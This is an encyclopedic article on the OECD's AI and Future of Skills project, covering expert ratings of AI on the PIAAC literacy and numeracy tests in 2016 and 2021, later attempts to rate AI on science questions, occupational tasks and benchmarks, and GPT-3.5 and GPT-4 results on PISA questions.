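# The OECD AI and Future of Skills Project and the 2025 AI Capability Indicators

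## The OECD's question and the adult skills test behind it

The AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) project compares what artificial intelligence can do with what people can do, skill by skill. It is a research programme of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based international organisation that gathers comparable data on its member countries and advises their governments on policy. The project's main product is the AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine scales that the OECD released in June 2025. The work began in 2016 as a much smaller effort, with a group of computer scientists and a test written for adults.

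The AI and Future of Skills project is based at the Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI), part of the OECD's Directorate for Education and Skills. The OECD brochure *Centre for Educational Research and Innovation* (2023) describes CERI as a producer of comparative research and indicators and a test bed for new tools. Experts nominated by the participating countries sit on its governing board. The OECD also runs PISA, which has tested 15-year-olds around the world for 25 years. In the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the project team describes its long-term aim as "a PISA for AI".

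Stuart Elliott leads the project. He earned a doctorate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then trained in cognitive psychology as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. According to his OECD profile, he has also led studies of educational tests and of information technology at the US National Academies. Elliott wanted to know which work skills AI can reproduce and how many people are better at those skills than AI, whereas economists who worried about automation had mostly asked which jobs machines would take.

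The second half of that question matters most to an education ministry. Elliott (2017), in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, starts from an old metaphor in economics, a race between technology and education in which new technology raises the demand for skilled workers and schools have to keep up. In the United Kingdom, services grew from 41% of employment in 1890 to 72% in 1998, while average schooling rose from 4.8 to 13.1 years. The metaphor has exceptions (nineteenth-century factories replaced skilled craftsmen with unskilled workers), and it assumes that people who study longer gain skills the machines lack. If AI acquires the skills that schools teach, more schooling helps only those who can get ahead of it, so it is necessary to count how many people can.

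CERI launched the full AIFS project in 2019, three years after Elliott's pilot study. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), the project had two guiding questions: which human capabilities will remain too difficult for AI and robots over the next few decades, and what education would let most people develop some work-related capabilities beyond those of AI and robots. Neither question is about forecasting employment. Elliott points out that a new production technology often takes a decade or more to spread through the economy, and sometimes never does.

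### Jobs, tasks and skills

The dominant approach in economics was to split each job into tasks and determine which of them a machine could do. It goes back to a 2003 study by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who assumed that computers could take over only routine tasks, those that follow rules exact enough for a programmer to write down. As computers got cheaper, employers would want fewer people for routine tasks and more for related tasks, such as developing and managing the machines.

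Machine learning then made it look feasible to automate some tasks that were thought impossible to codify, such as translation. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford asked instead what computers still could not do. They named three bottlenecks: perceiving and handling things in unstructured surroundings, creative tasks, and social tasks such as negotiating. According to the OECD's account of their method, AI researchers first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, using the task descriptions in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Frey and Osborne then chose nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks, such as "originality" for creative work. They estimated how these variables related to the 70 labels and used the result to predict a probability of automation for all 700 or so occupations. Combining the predictions with employment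 data, they estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk.

Much lower figures soon followed. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) objected that occupations labelled high-risk often still include much work that is hard to automate, and that people with the same job title may do quite different work. So they estimated the risk for individual jobs, using data on workers' tasks from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), and found 9% of jobs automatable on average across 21 OECD countries, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria. Two years later, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* used finer occupational categories and found 14% of jobs automatable across 32 countries. IZA World of Labor explained in *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) that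 this figure covers jobs with a probability of automation above 70%.

Both later studies built on the expert labels that Frey and Osborne had collected for their 70 occupations, but they treated differences between jobs in a new way. The drop from 47% to 9% therefore does not reflect a change in what machines can do. The mix of countries probably explains little of it, since even Austria came out at 12%. All three estimates depend on one round of expert judgements, which the OECD criticises on several grounds. The experts worked from one-line task descriptions with no indication of difficulty. It is unclear how they weighed essential tasks against minor ones, or whether they considered abilities that O*NET leaves out because every healthy person has them. Frey and Osborne did not report how far the experts agreed. Judging a whole job also requires knowledge of both AI and job design, which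 no single expert has.

Better descriptions and more careful reporting could fix some of those faults, but *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a chapter of the OECD's 2025 report on the indicators, raises two deeper objections to using tasks at all. The first is that a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, too many for anyone to take in, whereas the basic capabilities behind them are few. (A 2018 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock rated 2,069 work activities for their suitability for machine learning.) The second is that a single task usually requires several skills, and a given AI technique may affect each of them differently. For example, handling a customer's complaint takes language, memory for the company's rules and some sense of how angry the customer is. If the whole task is rated "not automatable",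 readers can't tell which of these skills AI lacks, so they have no warning when AI acquires it.

Both are good reasons not to describe AI in terms of tasks, but neither is a reason to think that task-based economics gets employment wrong. The OECD itself calls the task-based approach a major innovation in labour economics. Anyone who starts from skills and wants to draw conclusions about jobs must still find out which skills each job needs, and at what level, which means looking at the job's tasks.

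### How PIAAC works

For a first attempt, Elliott needed a short list of skills that are widely used at work and good data on how well people perform in them. The OECD already had both in PIAAC, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies. The survey tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers, and asks about their background and work. Its first cycle ran from 2011 to 2018 and covered about 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023).

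The questions imitate materials that adults meet in ordinary life, such as job postings, web pages, newspaper articles, household budgets and charts. The literacy test covers reading but not writing. An easy literacy question asks the reader to find one piece of information in a short text. A hard one may involve several long texts, require an inference, and include a passage that looks like the answer but isn't. Numeracy questions range from counting or understanding a simple percentage to combining several kinds of mathematical information presented abstractly.

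PIAAC places questions and people on the same 500-point scale, one for each of the three skills. A question's position depends on the share of respondents who answer it correctly. A person's position depends on how many questions they answer correctly and how difficult those questions are. The statistical method behind this, item response theory, links the two through a probability. Write θ for a person's score and b for a question's difficulty, both in points. PIAAC fixes the scale so that

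P(correct answer) = 0.67 when θ = b,

with the probability rising for easier questions and falling for harder ones. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* works through the case of someone who scores 300 in literacy. That person has a 97% chance with a question at 200, 95% at 250, 67% at 300 and only 28% at 350.

To make the scores readable, the OECD cuts the scale into bands. Literacy and numeracy have six: below PIAAC Level 1, then PIAAC Levels 1 to 5. Problem solving has four. Someone at the very bottom of a band would get about half of that band's questions right, and someone in the middle about two-thirds. Take a typical adult at the mid-point of PIAAC Level 2 in literacy. According to the OECD, this person answers 92% of PIAAC Level 1 questions correctly but only 26% of those at PIAAC Level 3. (The average performer in the whole survey is somewhat stronger,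 with 43% at PIAAC Level 3.)

A person "at PIAAC Level 2" thus still fails about a third of Level 2 questions. The label summarizes a person's success rates across all the questions, which are high on easy ones and drop steeply on hard ones. This works well for people but may not work for a machine, because the order of difficulty comes entirely from human answers, and the questions most people get wrong are not necessarily the ones a computer gets wrong.

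### Why give a human test to a machine?

An advantage of PIAAC questions over the one-line task descriptions in O*NET is that they show experts the actual text, chart or photograph and exactly what the test-taker has to do with it. Experts need to assume much less about the task, so two of them are more likely to be judging the same thing. They may still disagree about AI, but a vague description is less likely to be the cause.

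PIAAC also has test results for workers in many countries, along with data on how often they use each skill in their jobs. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems) give a policy maker little information about how a score relates to the abilities of a working population. Placing AI on the same scale as the workers lets researchers count those who use a skill every day and are better at it than AI, which was the second half of Elliott's question.

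The exercise is also easy to repeat. The literacy and numeracy tests together contain 113 questions, and researchers can give the same questions to experts again after five years, or to an AI system. Because the test stays the same, any change in the result must come from AI or from the people judging it. Teachers and education officials, the project's natural audience, are already familiar with such tests.

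The OECD traces two well-known dangers back to the pilot. The first is overfitting, where developers fit a system so closely to a test that it fails on tasks only slightly different. When a person answers a sample of reading questions well, it is safe to infer that they can read other texts of the same kind. The inference is weaker for a machine, and weaker still when the set of questions is small and fixed. The OECD attributed the problem to AI systems being "narrow", each trained for a specific task. That explanation fits today's language models less well, because they handle many tasks. A related problem remains, since a model's training data may have included the test questions or close copies of them.

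The second danger is that people who write tests for humans take some abilities for granted. Adult numeracy tests do not check whether candidates can see or have common sense. One PIAAC question requires counting packaged bottles in a picture. Most adults find it easy, and the arithmetic is trivial for a computer, but the experts in the 2016 pilot rated AI lowest on this question because the packaging made many of the bottles unrecognisable to a machine. The question is a misleading measure of AI's numeracy because it mainly tests a machine's vision.

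The OECD criticized work tasks for mixing several skills, but the questions in the test that was supposed to avoid this problem mix them too. A test question is still small enough for an expert to identify the part that causes difficulty, which is much harder with an entire occupation. But a total "numeracy" score needs more caution for AI than for a person.

PIAAC also covers a narrow range of skills. Many jobs depend on common sense, expert reasoning, vision, physical movement or dealing with other people, and PIAAC measures none of these directly, so Elliott presented his study as exploratory. A machine could answer every question correctly and still be unable to do most people's work. Elliott could use the test to answer his question for three skills, and the project's later publications are largely attempts to answer it for the others.

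### The project's main publications

- 27 October 2017: *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, Elliott's report on the 2016 pilot with PIAAC.
- 18 November 2021: *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, the OECD's review of ways to classify and test human and machine abilities.
- 2023: *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, the OECD's follow-up to the pilot.
- 16 November 2023: the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, on methods for evaluating AI.
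- 3 June 2025: *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, in which the OECD presents the nine scales in a beta version.

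## What computer scientists judged AI could do on the adult skills test, 2016 and 2021

In 2016 Elliott gathered 11 computer scientists for two days and asked them whether a computer could solve each PIAAC question in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. They answered Yes, No or Maybe. They worked in fields such as language processing, computer vision and commonsense reasoning, and Elliott had found them through recommendations from other computer scientists and from social scientists who study AI and the economy. He told them to consider techniques that researchers had already demonstrated, even if hardly any employer used them yet. The results are expert ratings of what AI could do, and nobody ran a system on the questions.

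According to the OECD's *Setting the stage*, the opening chapter of its 2023 report, the ratings put computers near PIAAC Level 2 in all three skills. More than half of adults in OECD countries score at that level or below. Elliott then combined the ratings with PIAAC's data on workers and found that 62% of workers in OECD countries used these skills every day at a proficiency that computers were close to reproducing. Another 25% did not use them daily, and the remaining 13% used them every day and were clearly better than computers.

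Elliott doubted that more education, the usual advice to workers overtaken by machines, would be enough. No country's education system brings the vast majority of its adults above the level that computers were close to reproducing. Workers had been using literacy more often since the 1990s, but most of the increase came from people with low or moderate proficiency, and he expected computers to reverse it.

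### How the follow-up worked

The OECD repeated the exercise for literacy and numeracy in 2021. Six of the 11 experts had taken part in the 2016 pilot, and most of the other five joined on the first group's recommendation. The pilot's two-day meeting had left little time to discuss technical details, so this time the experts worked online over several weeks.

According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, the experts received the test a week in advance and then had two weeks to rate 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions. They rated each question from 0% (a firm no) to 100% (a firm yes) in steps of 25, with 50% meaning "Maybe", or answered "Don't know". The scale combines what AI can do with how sure the expert is, so 25% means that AI probably can't solve the question, not that it would succeed one time in four.

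The OECD had no reason to think that anyone had built a system for PIAAC, so the experts had to imagine one. They could assume only techniques that the research literature already covered well. A research team would have one year and USD 1 million to adapt these techniques to the test, for example by training a system on similar questions. The team would have to build one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions, a condition that caused most of the problems later.

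Ten days after the survey, the experts met online for four hours. Each had a sheet comparing their own ratings with the group average, and they discussed the questions they disagreed on most. Afterwards they could change their survey answers. The OECD adapted this procedure from the Delphi method, in which experts rate independently, see how the group rated, and rate again until they converge. The OECD allowed more discussion than a classic Delphi study does, because only one expert in the group might know of a system that could do a particular task.

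None of the 11 experts changed a rating, so the published figures are first-round opinions and don't show the convergence that a Delphi study aims for.

To turn the ratings into a score, the OECD counted 75% and 100% as Yes, counted 0% and 25% as No, and left out "Maybe" and "Don't know". If more than half of the remaining experts said Yes, the question counted as one that AI could answer. The OECD excluded questions without a majority either way. The score is the share of the remaining questions with a Yes majority.

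### Literacy: about 80%

The table applies this rule to the literacy test, using figures from the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*. The fourth column is derived from the published percentages.

| Difficulty of the questions | Questions | Questions with a majority | Majority said Yes | AI's score | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIAAC Level 1 and below | 7 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 90% |
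| PIAAC Level 2 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 93% | 68% |
| PIAAC Level 3 | 23 | 22 | 15 | 68% | 43% |
| PIAAC Level 4 and above | 12 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20% |
| All questions | 57 | 54 | 43 | 80% | 50% |

The experts expected AI to answer 43 of the 54 questions, or 80%. An average adult would get about half right, an adult in the middle of PIAAC Level 3 would get 67%, and one in the middle of Level 4 would get 86%. The OECD places AI roughly at Level 3. Since only about 10% of adults score above that level, the OECD concluded that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy.

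The two right-hand columns measure slightly different things. The figure for adults is an average chance of success, while the figure for AI is the share of questions that most experts thought it could answer. A question that splits the experts six to four therefore counts as much as one on which all ten say Yes, and a real system could have scored well above or below 80%. In the pilot, Elliott averaged the ratings instead. His method takes minority opinions into account, but if half the experts answer 0% and half answer 100%, the average of 50% looks like middling ability when it reflects disagreement.

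The literacy result changes fairly little when the experts' answers are counted differently. The OECD tried giving less weight to hesitant answers and counting "Maybe" as half a Yes, and the total stayed between 80% and 83%. Requiring a two-thirds majority left 48 questions and noticeably changed the score only for the hardest group, where the experts judged that AI could answer six of seven questions instead of seven of ten. On average, 78% of the experts who took a side agreed with the majority. The most pessimistic expert expected AI to score 46%, close to the average adult's score, and the most optimistic expected 100%.

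One in five answers was still "Maybe" or "Don't know". According to the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, the experts thought AI could answer 94% of the questions that ask for a piece of information in a text, 71% of those that require connecting different parts of it, and only 44% of those that require evaluating it, such as judging whether a source is credible. People also find evaluation questions hardest, but the average adult's success rate falls less steeply, from 57% to 37%.

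The experts also disagreed about questions with charts. One PIAAC Level 2 question shows a short newspaper article with two bar charts that rank ten countries on financial indicators, and asks which two countries fall within a certain range. A reader can ignore the article and find the answer in the charts. Some experts argued that a system could learn to do this from enough similar charts, well within the hypothetical budget of USD 1 million. Others replied that no general question-answering system could yet handle text, charts and images together, and that this budget would not buy the breakthroughs needed to build one. The optimists thought that a budget above USD 10 million would be enough to master the literacy test, while the pessimists did not think money was the obstacle.

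The ratings differed because the experts disagreed about how much understanding the test demands. A system can sometimes find the right passage by matching its wording to the question, and experts who accepted such shortcuts gave higher ratings. Experts who had in mind a system that could also answer similar questions outside the test thought it would need to interpret meaning, and gave lower ratings. Both groups largely agreed that a system trained on enough similar examples could solve most of the questions one by one, but would have no practical use beyond PIAAC. If they are right, a high score is poor evidence that AI could do the reading people do at work.

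### Numeracy: about two-thirds, with little agreement

Under the same rule, AI's numeracy score was 66%, against 57% for the average adult. The experts reached a majority on 53 of the 56 questions. AI's score was 67% on the easiest group of questions, 75% at PIAAC Level 2, 63% at Level 3 and 40% above Level 3, where only five questions counted.

This numeracy score is much weaker evidence than the one for literacy. Of the original 11 experts, four thought AI would do badly on the numeracy test and four thought it would do well. The average majority was only 62%, and a single vote often decided whether a question counted as solved. Only 18 questions remained under the two-thirds rule, which the OECD considered too few to evaluate AI. The experts disagreed even though they were more certain of their answers than in literacy, with 12% "Maybe" or "Don't know" instead of 20%.

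The experts disagreed mainly because they were rating different kinds of system. The OECD had asked about one system that could take the whole test, but some experts considered whether a system could be specially trained to solve each question. Others imagined a general system that could reason about any question of this kind. For example, one PIAAC Level 2 question shows a salesperson's travel log and asks how much money she should get back for her last trip, which requires multiplying the miles by a fixed rate and adding a daily allowance. The first group rated AI high on this question because a system could learn to read such tables from enough examples. The second group accepted that AI might solve this one question, but rated it low because they doubted that anyone could combine solutions to all the questions in a single system.

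The designs that the experts proposed in the discussion followed the same division:

- One of the optimists suggested training a separate system for each type of question, with a classifier to pass each question to the right one. The experts thought this was already possible, but such a system would fail if the questions changed slightly.
- An expert with middling ratings preferred to build separate components for language, images, analogies and problem solving, and combine them.
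- Some of the low raters wanted a single model that learns from text, images and many kinds of task at once, a technique they considered immature.

The same problem had come up with literacy, but it was worse with numeracy. The numeracy questions use more graphs, maps, tables and pictures, so a single system has to handle more formats. The experts also thought AI researchers had studied these kinds of questions less, though they did not consider the questions inherently harder for machines.

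AI's scores also varied with difficulty differently from people's. An adult at PIAAC Level 2 gets 89% of the easiest numeracy questions right, but the experts gave AI only 67% on these and a higher score on the next group up in difficulty. This can happen with questions like the packaged-bottles one from the pilot, where the counting is easy but recognising the bottles is hard for AI. Some experts proposed listing the abilities each question requires and rating AI on each one separately. The experts would first have had to agree on a list, so the OECD instead asked them to write down which parts of a question AI could handle.

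In September 2022 the OECD brought in four specialists in AI's mathematical reasoning to rate the numeracy test again. It gave them a fuller description of the skills in the test and nine sample questions, and asked each to describe a single system for the whole test before giving ratings. One of the four gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ones and two were in between. Adding their ratings to those of the original 11 made little difference to the overall result.

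This time the experts understood the task in the same way but disagreed about how to treat the year of preparation. Since the first survey, Google had released Minerva, a language model further trained on quantitative problems, and other laboratories were working on models that handle both text and images. Three of the specialists thought AI was so close to solving the test that a year of work would probably be enough. The fourth also expected AI to solve it within a year, but he rated only the techniques available that day. Because the field was moving so fast, allowing a year of preparation meant asking experts to forecast progress rather than rate present ability. The OECD concluded that future instructions should set a shorter period.

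### What changed between 2016 and 2021

To compare the two rounds, the OECD recalculated the 2016 results with the majority rule. The literacy score rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021. The gain was largest on the hardest questions, where the score rose from 20% to 70%, though there were few of these questions. The obvious explanation is the arrival in 2018 of large language models such as GPT and BERT, which developers train on huge amounts of text and then adapt to particular tasks.

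A different mix of experts could also have raised the score. To check this, the OECD looked only at the six people who took part both times, and found an even larger rise, from 48% to 85%. The increase in the experts' average ratings across the full groups is less certain. The OECD calls it statistically significant at p = 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 11 people in each group, only a very large change would pass the test comfortably.

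In numeracy the raw comparison went the other way. The score fell by 14 points, and by 35 points on the hardest questions. Taken literally, AI had become worse at arithmetic and reading graphs in five years. The OECD called this implausible and gave several reasons for discounting it:

- In 2021 some experts judged AI against a more demanding standard, a general system that solves varied problems as people do. Vasile Rus, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, went from an average rating of 70% in 2016 to 2% in 2021, and gave this as his reason.
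- The composition of the group mattered. Among the six experts who took part both times, the numeracy score rose at every level of difficulty, for example from 54% to 93% at PIAAC Level 3.
- In 2016 there was little research on this kind of mathematical problem, so the experts may have overestimated what AI could do.

The OECD concluded that AI's numeracy had probably changed little over the period. That is reasonable, but it is based on the experts' discussions and on knowledge of the research field, not on the ratings. The literacy rise is more believable, partly because it matches progress that researchers had already measured by running systems on benchmarks. Expert ratings collected five years apart, with a new answer scale and a partly new group, are a poor way to measure how much AI has improved.

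### How many workers this concerns

For the 2023 report, the OECD again compared AI with workers, this time one skill at a time. Across the countries in PIAAC, 70% of workers use literacy every day. Of all workers, 59% use it daily and have a proficiency at or below that of AI, with 27% at PIAAC Level 3, the same level as AI, and 32% below it. The equivalent share for numeracy is 27% if AI is at Level 2 and 44% if it is at Level 3.

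The 59% is close to Elliott's 62% from 2016, even though the experts now rated AI's literacy much higher. The two figures cover different sets of skills, and they were probably also calculated with a similar proficiency cutoff. In the 2023 data, 38% of workers use literacy daily at PIAAC Level 3 or above, but only 11% do so above Level 3. Elliott's 13% is close to that 11%, so he must have counted most workers at Level 3 among those whom computers were "close to reproducing", although the ratings put computers nearer Level 2. The change in these shares therefore doesn't measure AI's progress.

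These figures also do not measure how many jobs are at risk. A worker counts as a daily user of literacy after reading a single email. Every day, 52% of workers read letters, memos or emails, while only 8% read professional journals. Most daily users also need other skills: 36% of all workers combine literacy with at least five others, such as planning or persuading people, and fewer than 1% use literacy alone. A machine that reads better than these workers could take over part of their work, but whether employers would use it depends on cost, regulation and other factors.

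In Finland, the best performer in literacy, 25% of workers are at PIAAC Levels 4 and 5, compared with 10% in the median country. Even if a country improved its schooling enough to match Finland, three-quarters of its workers would still be at or below the level that the experts assigned to AI in 2021.

### The forecast for 2026

Both times, experts also predicted how AI would do on the test in 2026. In the pilot, only Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser did so, and they were the three most sceptical about AI's numeracy at the time. They expected AI to solve 80% of the hardest literacy questions by 2026, but only 40% of the hardest numeracy questions.

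A majority of the 11 experts expected AI to solve every literacy question and every numeracy question by 2026. The four specialists, who each gave one rating for the whole numeracy test, also pointed to complete success. The experts had disagreed about what AI could do in 2021, but they largely agreed about what it would be able to do in 2026. The OECD concluded that if the forecast was right, even very good readers might not be able to compete with AI, and schools might need to concentrate on teaching students to work with it.

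ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about a year after the main survey. It was built on a more advanced version of GPT-3, the model many of the experts had in mind when giving their ratings. The pessimists' main objection in 2021 was the lack of a general-purpose model that could take in text, charts and photographs. Such models have since become ordinary products, and the forecast has very likely come true. The OECD's two studies cannot confirm this because they contain only expert ratings. Confirming it would require giving a current model all 113 questions, including the pictures, and scoring its answers.

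## The search for wider measures of AI, 2021 to 2024

PIAAC covers three skills, and most jobs need many more. In October 2020, a year before the second round of PIAAC ratings, the AIFS project held a two-day online workshop to decide which capabilities to assess and which tests to use. It invited psychologists and computer scientists, and their papers make up most of *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*.

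The OECD wanted measures that were valid, reliable and meaningful to policy makers who know little about AI. Valid measures assess the capability they are meant to assess. Reliable ones give consistent results when the same procedure is repeated with other experts or in another year, a standard the 2021 numeracy ratings would fail. To be meaningful to policy makers, the measures had to cover the full range of skills and compare AI with people.

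### Psychologists' tests and computer scientists' tests

Psychologists have been testing people for about a century, and they derived their best-known lists of abilities from the results using factor analysis, which finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to score high. If people who do well on one memory test usually do well on others, psychologists infer a general memory ability, and a short test can then stand in for a wide range of tasks. Experts warned the OECD that these correlations among people's scores need not hold among machines.

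Computer scientists design their own tests for machines. Besides benchmarks, they run competitions such as RoboCup, in which robots play football, and evaluation campaigns, in which an institute tests systems against fixed criteria. These tests also include tasks that are rare in tests for humans, such as identifying the language of a text or generating realistic images. But there were many such tests, and nobody had classified them systematically.

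The workshop produced conflicting advice. School tests naturally appeal to education ministries, and some AI researchers liked them too. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities with education tests* cites Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni, who argued in 2016 that such tests are easy to understand and score, and that their questions range from simple ones to ones that require deep understanding.

Another possible source of measures was research on animals, young children and brain function, which offers tests of abilities that designers of adult tests take for granted, such as crossing a cluttered room, following simple speech or predicting what will happen to a glass pushed off a table. Lucy Cheke, Marta Halina and Matthew Crosby contributed a chapter on these common-sense skills and on testing AI with tasks from psychology.

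Industrial psychologists start from the job. Britta Rüschoff, for example, described the examinations in German vocational training, including those for manufacturing technicians. Job tasks like these give a better idea of whether AI could be useful in a workplace, but the OECD's main complaint about job tasks was that they require several capabilities at once.

The OECD sorted the tests by whether they were designed for people or for AI, and by whether they isolate one capability or combine several. It concluded that a full assessment would have to draw on all these kinds of test. That was a sensible answer to the question of which tests to use, but it left open how to combine the results of a reading test, a robot competition and a nursing exam.

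### A larger panel rates science questions

In 2021 and 2022 the project tried out three sources of evidence: expert ratings on school tests, expert ratings on occupational tasks, and existing direct tests of AI. It published the results in *Volume 2*.

For the school tests, the OECD wanted to know whether a larger panel would give better ratings. It took 20 published science questions from PISA and first had 12 experts who already knew the project rate and discuss them. It then asked 189 other computer scientists to rate the questions online without talking to one another. It hoped that random errors would cancel out across many independent judgements and that no forceful colleague could sway the group. Of the 189, 63 expressed interest and 33 finished, and the OECD found that payment was a large part of why they did.

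The instructions had also changed. The PIAAC experts had considered the hypothetical budget of USD 1 million too small, so the new raters could assume an effort on the scale of a major commercial AI project. The table shows the new raters' average confidence that AI could answer the questions.

| Difficulty of the science questions | 12 core experts | 33 new experts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 73% |
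| Medium | 62% | 53% |
| Hard | 56% | 45% |

The new experts were somewhat more cautious, but their ratings followed the same pattern and they disagreed about as much as the core group did. The OECD decided that the extra experts were not worth the cost and went back to small groups, whose discussions at least reveal the reasons behind a rating. Expert time was also limited. Elliott estimates in *Project goals, constraints and next steps* that probably only several hundred people worldwide are qualified to do the ratings, and each test takes them several hours.

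The similarity of the two groups is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because a bigger panel averages out individual mistakes but can't correct one that most of the field shares.

### Examination tasks for nurses, metalworkers and cosmetologists

The second source was a set of practical tasks from examinations that certify workers in Germany and the United States, such as a nurse moving a paralysed patient or a product designer creating a new container lid. Twelve experts rated 13 such tasks in July 2022, as Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. Their average confidence that AI could do the whole task ranged from 10% to 92%. It was high for the dental assistants' tasks and much lower for tasks that required precise hand movements. On nine tasks, at least seven experts gave the same verdict, judging four feasible for AI and five not yet feasible.

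The ratings may have depended partly on how much information the experts had about a task. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings. For example, the experts' confidence was 35% for a manicure, which had a short description, and 19% for a chemical wave, which had a long one. A manicure may simply be easier and safer for a robot, so this comparison is weak evidence. But another task required a 3D computer model of a part without identifying the part, so the experts had to guess whether it was something like a cup or a car. Some experts also knew little about hairdressing or metalwork. One expert's ratings averaged 30% across the 13 tasks, and another's averaged 73%.

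The experts also pointed out that errors build up over a sequence of steps. If a robot has a 95% chance of getting each of ten independent steps right, its chance of completing the task is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An expert who correctly judges that AI could do every step can therefore still misjudge whether it could do the whole task.

In September the project tried rating capabilities instead of whole tasks. For each of nine of the 13 tasks, it picked out the most relevant capabilities from a McKinsey Global Institute list of 18. The experts used three levels to rate both what AI can do and what the job demands of a person. The project then calculated the share of capabilities on which AI was at least as good as the job required. Kalamova concedes that this treats all capabilities as equally important. A robot with nine of the ten capabilities needed to lift a patient would score 90%, but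 it could not do the job if the missing capability were a safe grip.

The experts liked the idea but found the scale confusing. The example given for "natural language generation" was a web search result, which belongs under finding information. The scale's quartiles did not match its "human-level" benchmark, so it was unclear what human-level meant. Only a few levels had an example as concrete as picking up an egg. The experts asked for clear thresholds, real-world examples and at least five levels.

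Elliott also noticed that the experts in the exercise spent most of their time on abilities that people rarely learn at school, such as recognizing what needs doing in a workplace, applying general knowledge to a messy situation, and seeing and moving. He calls these common capabilities, to distinguish them from basic ones that most people learn in school, such as reading, and from professional ones, such as advanced reasoning in medicine or plumbing.

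If AI acquires the basic and professional capabilities first, there may be less need for what formal education teaches, while if it acquires the common ones first, many people who rely on them at work may need more schooling. Elliott expects AI to displace large numbers of people only if it advances quickly on all three.

### Existing tests of AI systems

The project had originally planned to build its indicators from expert ratings alone. It assumed that the experts would know how AI systems had done on benchmarks and would take this into account. But the experts kept talking about the benchmarks themselves, and they objected that human tests measure the differences that matter for decisions about people, which may not be the ones that matter for AI. The project therefore commissioned three pieces of work on direct tests, which the OECD describes in *Volume 2*:

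- Anthony Cohn and José Hernández-Orallo drew up a list of features by which to judge an AI test, and tried it out on 36 benchmarks.
- Guillaume Avrin, Elena Messina and Swen Ribeiro sorted the evaluation campaigns of two national measurement institutes, one French and one American, by the capabilities they covered, and looked for capabilities that nobody had evaluated.
- Yvette Graham combined the results of major language benchmarks into a single measure of AI's language ability, with links to how people would be expected to do.

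The project found many direct tests of AI, but they were hard to combine. The tests vary in quality and leave out some human skills. Most have no human results for comparison, and the rest often rely on small samples or on specialists. Researchers also move on to a harder benchmark once AI systems can do the current one. This makes it difficult to build an indicator that stays valid for years, as the OECD's statistics on people do.

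Elliott concluded that the project needed both benchmarks and expert judgement, because the usefulness of each changes as AI improves at a task. While a task is far beyond AI, nobody builds a benchmark for it, but experts can easily agree that AI fails. Once researchers start working on the task, experts may miss the latest results and disagree, but by then there are benchmarks. When AI has mastered the task, researchers stop testing it, and expert judgement is again the only source of evidence. Even while benchmarks are in use, experts have to choose them and explain their limits.

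The project's experience only partly fits this account. The experts disagreed most about numeracy, which was not clearly beyond AI's abilities but lacked benchmarks resembling the PIAAC questions. So expert judgement is probably least reliable for tasks that AI might soon manage but that have no good benchmark, and there is little other evidence about those tasks.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer PISA questions

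In 2023 the project commissioned AI researchers to run two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on PISA questions in reading, mathematics and science. According to the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 35% of a set of mathematics tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 answered 40% in March 2023, compared with a student average of 51%. In reading and science, both models beat the average student. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* puts GPT-3.5 at 73% in reading and 66% in science.

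These scores show how two early models performed and are no guide to what AI can do today. Even the size of the improvement in mathematics is uncertain. In *ChatGPT and PISA*, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, gives a starting figure of 28% for March 2022. He attributes that score to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released only in November of that year.

The GPT models' scores of 35% and 40% in mathematics do not necessarily show that the experts were far too optimistic in 2021, when they put AI at 66% on PIAAC numeracy. PISA mathematics is a different test, written for 15-year-olds. The experts had also allowed for a year of paid preparation, whereas the researchers ran the GPT models as they were.

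GPT-3.5 attempted 16 of the science questions that the experts had rated in 2022. It solved 12, including all the easy ones. The experts had given high ratings to 11 of those 12 and rated the other at an uncertain 47%. Of the four questions that GPT-3.5 failed, the experts had rated two as more likely solvable than not, at 55% and 62%. The OECD takes this as evidence that experts can correctly assess the current state of AI.

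Sixteen questions are too few to support that conclusion. If a rating above 50% counts as a Yes, the experts were right about 13 of them, but someone who answered Yes every time would have been right about 12. The experts were also rating a system that developers had adapted to the test, so GPT-3.5's failure on a question does not show that the experts were wrong about it.

### From human tests to mixed evidence

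By the end of 2023 the project had stopped looking for one test to measure everything. Elliott planned a scale for each capability, with example tasks to mark the levels from easy to hard. Benchmarks would measure AI's performance at the middle levels, and experts would judge its performance at levels too easy or too hard for any current benchmark. Questions from PISA and PIAAC would serve as examples in areas where good human tests existed.

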